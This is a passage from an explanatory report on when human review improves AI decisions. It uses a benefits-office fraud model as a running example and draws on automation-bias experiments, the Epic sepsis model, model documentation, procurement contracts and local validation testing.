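If caseworkers review only the flagged claims, wrong outputs outnumber right ones by about six to one, so *d* / *f* has to exceed only 0.16, and almost anyone who reads the file will improve the decisions. Among the 9,425 unflagged claims, the model has missed 20 frauds and is right about the other 9,405, so *d* / *f* would have to exceed 470. A caseworker who caught all 20 frauds but wrongly suspected one in 400 honest claimants would still add more errors than they removed.

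The same caseworker can thus improve decisions when reviewing the cases the model flags and worsen them when reviewing the cases it clears. The model is close to 95% accurate, but the office can learn almost nothing from that figure about whether to review the flags.

### What the test assumes, and what errors cost

The test assumes that somebody can eventually establish the right answer. In a fraud case, that may take a year or never happen. The test also assumes that nobody else corrects the reviewer's mistakes, though a claimant's appeal might correct them.

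Its least safe assumption is that *d* and *f* stay the same when the model changes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a strong algorithm may produce worse joint results than a weaker one. If he is right, the careful caseworker's 60% would fall once the model got down to 20 errors, and the figure of 37 is optimistic. Sending a caseworker only doubtful claims might instead make them look harder, but it might also make them override too freely.

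Some plans for choosing which cases people should check ignore reviewers' errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always correct so that it can study the other parts of the problem. That sets *d* at 100% and *f* at zero, so extra review never adds an error and only the budget limits it. An office that used such a plan with real caseworkers would review too much.

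Some errors also do more harm than others. We can account for this by multiplying the right-hand side of the test by the harm of making a right output wrong, divided by the harm of leaving a wrong output in place. If leaving a wrong output in place does twice as much harm as making a right one wrong, the hasty caseworker needs a ratio above 4.5 instead of 9. The caseworker's ratio is 6, so the review is worthwhile even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 115.

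In the benefits office, a wrong flag that stands stops an honest person's payments, and a correct flag that a caseworker clears lets a fraud continue. If the office considers the first error five times as bad, the ratio it needs for reviewing flagged claims falls from 0.16 to about 0.03. The ratio for unflagged claims rises from 470 to about 2,350, because the caseworker's mistakes on those claims hurt honest people.

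Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much staff time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example, tested on an AI reviewer rather than people, in which looking up one line of a financial statement takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. The office can do a similar calculation. When the model makes 100 errors, the careful caseworker spends 167 hours to remove a net 33 of them, or about five hours each. Reviewing only the 100 doubtful claims from the better model takes about two and a half hours for each error removed.

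All of this requires values for *d* and *f*. An office can measure them only by testing its own reviewers, but published experiments give some idea of what to expect.

### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers had edited the system's recommendations so that its accuracy fell from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

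In the first block the physicians were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. The formula implies that they rejected between about 10% and 21% of the system's right recommendations, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught. With nine right recommendations for each wrong one, those rejections caused more errors than the physicians corrected.

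In the last block the system was wrong on every recording, so the 58% that the physicians got right is their catch rate. They also did better than the system alone in the two middle blocks. Review by the same physicians made the results worse when the system was good and better when it was bad, as expected from the test.

The physicians were still worse off than if they had never seen the bad recommendations. Half of them recorded their own answer before seeing the system's, but this precaution did not improve final answers overall. Those unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, and in the last three blocks they were better than the answers the physicians gave with the system's help.

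These physicians had read that the model was trained on data from 1,500 people aged up to 21. They had also read that it was 96% accurate overall in tests, classifying 97% of abnormal recordings and 89% of normal ones correctly. By these figures, it was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss an abnormal heart sound, but the figures became badly out of date during the experiment. Only six physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led the physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

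The experiment was harsher than a normal clinic in some ways. The physicians could not examine the patient and had only a recording and a few facts. A real system would also rarely collapse so quickly, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. On the other hand, the physicians were not tired, rushed or responsible for a ward.

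### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier gives both rates for people with much more experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists place each scan in a standard category of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 20%, 25% and 46% of the time, respectively. The last three figures are catch rates if a catch means changing a wrong suggestion to the right category. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, the formula gives final error rates of about 38%, 36% and 29%. Accepting every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%, so review reduced errors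 only for the very experienced radiologists, and only slightly.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these results directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new product. Wrong suggestions were also unusually common. But a more accurate system wouldn't necessarily make the radiologists' review look better. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer would need a ratio of 19, and the very experienced group reached about 2.6.

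*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read them again with AI six weeks later. On cancers that the AI missed, the share of cases the readers got right fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy scans where the AI raised a false alarm, that share rose from 21% to 39%.

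So the readers caught about 39% of each kind of error, but only the AI's missed cancers had made their readings worse. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise suppliers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. This was a pilot study with ten readers and cases chosen to contain many AI errors. It suggests that when the AI doesn't flag a case, a caseworker at the benefits office may overlook fraud they would otherwise have noticed.

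False alarms can mislead inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. Among scans where the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Experience helped more here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, though there were only a few readers at each level.

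### When the person is better than the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at the benefits office.

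The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the person or the model, whichever was better alone. Both can be true because a good model can improve a weak reviewer's results while the reviewer worsens the model's. Advertisements for AI tools usually quote the first comparison. An office deciding whether to add a reviewer to a model needs to compare the combination with the model alone.

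The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person to a better AI worsened its results by 0.54, while the combination outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design, the same pool of online workers and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. Workers spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so their review made the AI's decisions worse. Workers classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

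Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, so newer AI has not removed the problem. The results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments could explain this. The researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale.

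Both analyses average over very different tasks, and the results varied widely around the average. Results also vary between people doing the same job. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average for the whole court would have hidden.

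### A screening trial in which radiologists and AI did well

MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, provides evidence in favour of combining people with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women. Radiologists read half the women's scans with AI support and the other half by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI.

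Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The researchers' main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. This rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The result showed that the AI method was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

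The AI also decided how many radiologists read each scan. It scored every scan from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, while one read each of the rest. MASAI therefore tested a way of distributing radiologists' attention as well as reviewing the AI's outputs. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported results for the first 80,000 women, for whom the method cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women whose scans scored 10, and one for about every 5,000 whose scans scored 7 or less.

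This resembles the office that reviews 100 claims out of 1,000, except that the Swedish system flagged likely cancers, while the office's designers flagged likely errors by the model. A model can give a high score and still be wrong, so a high score can't replace an error profile.

The radiologists often overruled the system. It marked 490 scans as extra high risk, and the researchers had told radiologists to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling everyone would have put another 301 women through further tests. If none of the 301 had cancer, the radiologists rejected 85% of the false alarms, but some of these women may have had a cancer that only became apparent later.

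MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The radiologists were also a strong team, since 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and they could take difficult scans to a meeting of two colleagues.

### Call workers who rejected wrong scores

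Better evidence about overriding a faulty model comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores shown to workers were miscalculated.

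*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to study the workers' decisions. It recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were supposed to investigate cases labelled highest-risk unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. They sent 66% of all cases with that label for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

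Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators later opened a child-welfare case or found services necessary in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The workers had apparently noticed danger that the displayed score understated.

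These figures show that workers responded to something other than the displayed score, even when rejecting that score meant asking a supervisor. They do not give *d* and *f* for the test. "Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which may itself have been wrong about the child. Workers also had legitimate reasons to depart from a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also had no group of cases that the model decided alone.

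The workers had information from the phone call and could open the administrative records themselves. When the fault had replaced a family's history with zeros in the model's input, the correct history was often still in the county's data system. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not test each factor separately. They also ask whether people who joined after the score was introduced would do as well.

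The tool showed the workers a score with no explanation and none of the inputs, and nobody yet knew about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that seeing the inputs might have helped the workers detect the fault, or might have persuaded them to trust the tool's summary and stop looking at the records.

### What this does to the strong conclusion

The strong conclusion was that a reviewer who doesn't know the model is no safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) comes close to this, arguing that most evidence suggests letting people override an algorithm does not improve outcomes. The heart-sound and mammography experiments fit that view, as do most of the bail judges.

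Reviewers can improve an AI's decisions without knowing much about the model, if they can judge the cases themselves. Online workers who had at most a short description of the AI's accuracy raised its score on bird pictures from 73% to 90%, because they could recognise birds. Similar workers with the same kind of information about an equally accurate AI made the results worse when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, because they had no comparable ability to recognise them. The hotline example suggests that independent knowledge of the case can also make up for ignorance of the model in a real job with high stakes.

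Independent knowledge isn't always enough, since very experienced radiologists still accepted many wrong suggestions. But the hotline workers, who knew less about their model than the physicians assessing heart sounds knew about theirs, had a separate source of evidence that the fault had not affected. The physicians had only the recording to check their model's answer against.

The strong conclusion is too generous for a reviewer who knows neither the model nor the case. If the model is right more than half the time, that reviewer's random overrides make the office's decisions worse than they would be with no reviewer. A caseworker with only a name, a score and two minutes is close to that position, while one who can open the payroll records and call the employer is closer to the hotline workers.

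## Getting the missing knowledge from documents, contracts and local tests

The benefits office can fill in its knowledge list by reading what the designer has written, getting the supplier to promise more in the contract, and testing the model on the office's own claims. It makes sense to work in that order, because reading takes less work than testing. But the office can get the value of *e* for the break-even test only by testing the model.

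### What the documents contain

Designers describe their models mainly in *model cards*, short documents that state a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted designers to report test results separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for one group. *PASTA* (2026) describes model cards as one of the most influential kinds of AI documentation and compares them to nutrition labels.

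A *system card* covers a whole product, including the software and safeguards around the model. *Instructions for use* are the manual that EU law requires for high-risk systems. They explain what data the system needs, how to interpret its output and when not to rely on it. For the fraud model, the model card might show that the model often makes errors about people with several employers, and the instructions might include a warning not to run the model before the month's payroll files are complete.

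Many real documents lack the information needed to fill several rows of the office's list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and found major gaps in the information about datasets, limitations, safety and responsible use. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that model cards covered technical details comparatively well but did worse on incident reporting and notes about uncertainty. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß and Butzke (2025) drew on ten model cards, 26 ethics guidelines and other material. They found that designers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability, and overlooked fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

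Model updates are a particular problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) says documentation often stays the same when the model changes, so hospitals, schools and public agencies can't see what changed. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites earlier research that recommended adding version information to the standard template. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes "living" system cards that record each update and each hazard the designer has fixed, like a software change log.

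Counting empty fields can overstate how much information is missing. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study of more than 60,000 model cards in which only 16.8% had a section on ethics, but notes that a card may link to other documents that contain the missing information. The office should follow those links before it records a field as blank. *ES-Trace* did so and still found little about labour practices.

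The companies behind the best-known general-purpose models have become less open, by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

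Most of these companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions will score higher on them than it would on comparable new ones.

All these audits looked at public documents, and a paying customer may get more. In the index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. The office should therefore ask for the supplier's customer documentation before it concludes that the information is unavailable.

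### What to put in the contract

The office has the most leverage before it signs the contract. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, warns in *We're Not Done Yet* that a vendor keeps its training and validation processes private unless the contract requires disclosure.

In 2014 the UK was using voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test for visa applicants, an example of a government buying a system without knowing its error rate. Employees checked every flagged recording, but they had too little training, and the UK cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

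The benefits office could ask its supplier for four commitments, given here with invented terms:

- *Test results.* The supplier reports the share of frauds the model catches and the share of honest claims it flags, overall and for each group the office names. It also states where the test claims came from and how many were fraudulent. A bare number with no method behind it, like the ones AECL gave hospitals about the Therac-25, isn't enough.
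- *Access for testing.* The office may run any version on its own closed claims before using it, and may share the results with auditors and other offices.
- *Updates.* The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its data sources or its threshold, with new test results. The old version stays available until the office has tested the new one.
- *Incidents.* The supplier tells the office within five working days when any customer reports a serious error, and the office reports its own serious errors to the supplier. Under such a clause, AECL could not have told the hospital in Yakima that it knew of no similar injuries.

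Public buyers don't have to draft all these terms themselves. The City of Amsterdam has published standard terms for buying algorithmic systems, and the European Commission hosts model clauses for AI procurement that follow the AI Act's requirements. Both cover information about how the supplier developed the system and the buyer's right to audit it.

Suppliers will object that some of this information is a trade secret. That is a reasonable objection for source code, and the supplier of a fraud model can add that fraudsters could avoid detection if they knew exactly what triggers a flag. But error rates reveal neither the code nor the triggers, and the office can measure them without looking inside the model. A confidentiality agreement can cover most of the other information.

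Secrecy does more damage when an output is wrong and someone needs to find out why. MITRE describes a prisoner who was denied parole, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of an error in the data fed into COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Neither judges nor prisoners know how COMPAS reaches its scores. The benefits office should at least insist that caseworkers can see which facts about the claimant led to each flag, because they can check those against the file even if the formula stays secret. Claimants may need some of this information too. In Houston, a teachers' union successfully challenged a proprietary system for rating teachers on the grounds that teachers couldn't verify their own results.

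A contract can't make a supplier hand over knowledge that nobody has. If the fraud product is built on a general-purpose language model, the company that designed the model has probably never tested it on benefit claims and can't foresee every use its customers will find. That company is also unlikely to negotiate with one benefits office. The firm that turned the model into a fraud product chose that use, so it is the one to ask for tests on benefit claims. The office should also make the firm name the underlying model and version, and treat a switch to another one as an update.

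The office also has to say exactly what it wants. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that managers may not be used to stating their objectives as precisely as AI requires, and that developers unfamiliar with the business may misunderstand them. For example, "wrong flag" could mean a flag on someone who owes nothing, or on someone who was overpaid through an honest mistake. Until the contract specifies which, the supplier can report almost any error rate it likes. Attaching a dozen closed claims, each with the right answer and the reason for it, would probably prevent more confusion than a page of definitions.

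The office should also keep some of its closed claims from the supplier. MITRE reports that agencies have forgotten to do this when giving suppliers data to find patterns in, which left them with nothing to test the product on.

### Why the supplier's figures may not hold locally

In the earlier example, the share of flags that were right fell from 64% in the designer's test to 14% at the office, where fraud was rarer. An office can do the same calculation for any model if the supplier reports its *sensitivity* (the share of fraudulent claims it flags) and its *specificity* (the share of honest claims it does not flag). Suppose a rival supplier offers the office a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

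If 20% of claims are fraudulent, the model flags 160 frauds and 80 honest claims in every 1,000, so two in three flags are right. If only 2% are fraudulent, it flags 16 frauds and 98 honest claims, and only about one flag in seven is right. With *p* for the share of claims that are fraudulent, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

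The office can also use the formula in reverse to work out what to demand. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and two in three flags must be right, a model with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.2%. That means it could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 980 honest claimants, instead of 98.

Overall accuracy is no use for this purpose. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the rival model classifies about 90% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged a claim would classify 98% correctly.

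The calculation assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the office as in the supplier's test. They may differ, particularly if the supplier and the office count different things as fraud. A sepsis prediction model adopted by hundreds of US hospitals shows how large the difference can be.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed the model on data from three health organisations it didn't name, and it suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

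Epic's information sheet reported an "area under the curve", or AUROC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to look through nearly 7,000 flagged stays to find them.

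University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. A hospital that asked what the designer had trained the model to predict, which is the first row of the knowledge list, would have found the problem.

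Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
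| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of these rows. The model did no better than guessing in the last row, which comes closest to what a doctor wants from a warning. Kamran and colleagues note that leaving out later scores also gives the model less data, which may explain part of the drop. But the model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill probably reflected what clinicians already suspected.

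Epic had begun work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that didn't exist when it developed the first model. It also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune the new one on its own past patients.

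The new version is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the supplier's figures were fairly accurate.

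The four health systems still got very different results from nominally the same product. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold. Even with the threshold set appropriately for each system, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did worse at the two large referral hospitals, which had sicker patients and more sepsis that began after admission.

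Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Following that advice excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the test, because those patients already had sepsis before the model could produce a reliable score. A doctor who hasn't read the instruction might take a low early score as reassurance.

Wong and colleagues ran their test while the alerts were live, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the launch, which suggests the effect was small.

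According to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Running the model silently

Michigan tested the first version of the sepsis model when hospitals across the country were already using it. An office can test a model earlier by running it on real claims and hiding the flags from the caseworkers. This is a form of *local validation*, which means testing a model on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Hiding the flags is harder once people rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model with the alerts hidden, but their hospitals already used the alerts to care for patients.

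Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent run of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. The group first trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past cases. Then, for almost six months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores couldn't affect treatment, and nobody altered the model during the run.

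The researchers then compared the scores with what had happened in 198,494 hospital visits, using three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits involved sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, which the group had trained the model on, 11.4% of alerts were right, compared with 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two. The benefits office similarly has to choose whether to count a case as fraud when an investigator closes it as fraud or only when the finding survives an appeal, and it should choose before it sees the results. The second standard takes longer to establish but is closer to what the office wants to know.

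A hospital eventually has records for every patient, but a benefits office learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates. To find out what the model missed, it has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims too, which is expensive. With the rival model and 2% fraud, 1,000 claims leave 886 unflagged, of which 4 are fraudulent. A sample of 200 would contain about one fraud, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Measuring how often flags are right costs much less, and a small office may have to settle for that.

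It should also break the results down by group and by situation. Dutta and colleagues found that the model was good at picking out patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours in the emergency department (an AUROC of 0.90), but worse on the wards (0.82) and in intensive care (0.76). Small groups remain a problem even with a large sample. One racial category included only 36 patients with sepsis, so its results were very uncertain. The office's forty foster carers are too few for any statistics, so a caseworker should read those files in full.

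Next the office sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also flags more honest people. Dutta and colleagues set the threshold for a sepsis model with a common formula that weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Under that formula, the best threshold was 9. The model then caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find each case. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the same formula gave a threshold of 18.

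The benefits office shouldn't copy that formula. When the thing to detect is rare, giving the two measures equal weight treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. At 2.9% sepsis, it makes one missed case more than 30 times as bad as one false alarm, which might suit a hospital. At 2% fraud, it makes one missed fraud 49 times as bad as one honest person wrongly flagged. In the earlier example, the office thought that wrongly stopping someone's payments was five times worse than letting a fraud continue, so it needs a much higher threshold. It also has to consider staff time, because checking the rival model's 114 flags per 1,000 claims would take caseworkers 19 hours at ten minutes each and find at most 16 frauds.

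Before the run starts, the office should write down which results would stop the launch. It might decide to reject the model if fewer than one flag in five is right, if the model flags honest people in any group more than twice as often as honest people overall, or if caseworkers wouldn't have time to check the flags properly. The rival model would fail the first of these criteria. Once the office has paid for a model and the director has announced it, people will find reasons to accept one in seven, so it helps if the contract also lets the office withdraw without penalty if the model fails.

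This takes time and statistical skill that a small office may not have. Offices that use the same model could run the same test and share only the results. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did this. Each analysed its own patients and shared no patient data. The offices would still have to consider their results separately, since an average of Michigan's 14 and Emory's 37 would have suited neither.

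### What a local test cannot show

A local test gives little information about rare failures. If the office checks 1,000 claims and never sees a particular kind of error, that error could still affect up to about 3 claims in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An office that handles 100,000 claims a year might then get 300 of them wrong through an error its test missed.

The results also go out of date. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance week by week and found no decline, but their run lasted less than six months. According to MITRE, a model's performance can drift when the data, the environment or people's behaviour changes. A new benefit rule or a recession could change the claims that reach the office, and fraudsters may learn what to avoid. The office will need to keep monitoring the model after launch and repeat the test after each update.

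The test misses some errors because it compares the model with the office's own findings. If investigators have always overlooked a certain kind of fraud, a model that also overlooks it will look right. If they have always been too suspicious of seasonal workers, the test will count the model's wrong flags on those workers as correct.

A silent run also can't show what people will do once they see the output. Dutta and colleagues caution that good performance in a silent run doesn't mean patients will benefit. They know of only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model improved outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after one hospital introduced the alerts, but it compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis may simply have recorded more mild cases. For the benefits office, a silent run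 can estimate how often the model is wrong, but not the catch rate or the false override rate, because those depend on how caseworkers respond to flags they haven't yet seen.

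## Teaching reviewers about the model, and what the experiments show

The benefits office has pieced together an error profile from the supplier's documents and its own silent run, but its caseworkers haven't seen it. The argument from ignorance depends on the assumption that they would review better if they had. Experiments only partly support this. Learning where a model goes wrong helps people in some tasks, mainly those where they can work out the right answer themselves. General courses on AI and explanations of single outputs have worked less well.

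### What regulators want reviewers to learn

The EDPS wants deployers to teach reviewers how the system works, what its limits are, what their job involves, and which tools let them correct the system or take back control. Reviewers should also see a sample of the system's failures and learn how to respond to at least the common ones. They need to know the purpose of the review, which may require them to watch more closely for false alarms than for missed cases, or the reverse. If a task has no clear right answer, they need criteria for a good decision.

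In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often had too little training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them without evaluating them critically.

*Task 5* in the guidance from the ICO, a UK regulator, has more on statistics and psychology. It covers the basics of machine learning, how to read signs of uncertainty such as error bars, and how a pattern in a population differs from one person's circumstances. It also warns against automation bias and its opposite, dismissing a system out of distrust.

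A trainer could teach much of the ICO's list without seeing the fraud model, but the EDPS's sample of failures has to come from the model. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. Neither regulator says how much each item on its list improves decisions.

### Learning a model's errors from experience

Caseworkers might not need to be told about the model's errors if they could learn them on the job. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to test how well people do this. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin advised them whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice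 cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so to do well they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

When Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as always misjudging small circles, workers gradually learned it from the feedback after each choice. One worker first decided that Marvin got small red circles wrong, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Workers did worse when the rule had two parts instead of one, and they generally did worse when the objects had more features. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

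Workers learned very little when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The share who made the best choice stayed close to half. The rule was still worth knowing, because accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects earned an average of one cent each (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but the scattered errors made the rule hard to spot.

A fraud model's errors are likely to be scattered too. The office's model is often wrong about people with several employers, but it is sometimes right about them and sometimes wrong about everyone else. Unlike Marvin's users, caseworkers also don't get feedback after each decision. The supplier can look through thousands of test claims and find a pattern that one caseworker would probably never notice, which is a good reason to tell caseworkers about it. But Bansal and colleagues never told anyone the rule, so their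 experiment can't show whether telling people works.

### Telling people where the model fails

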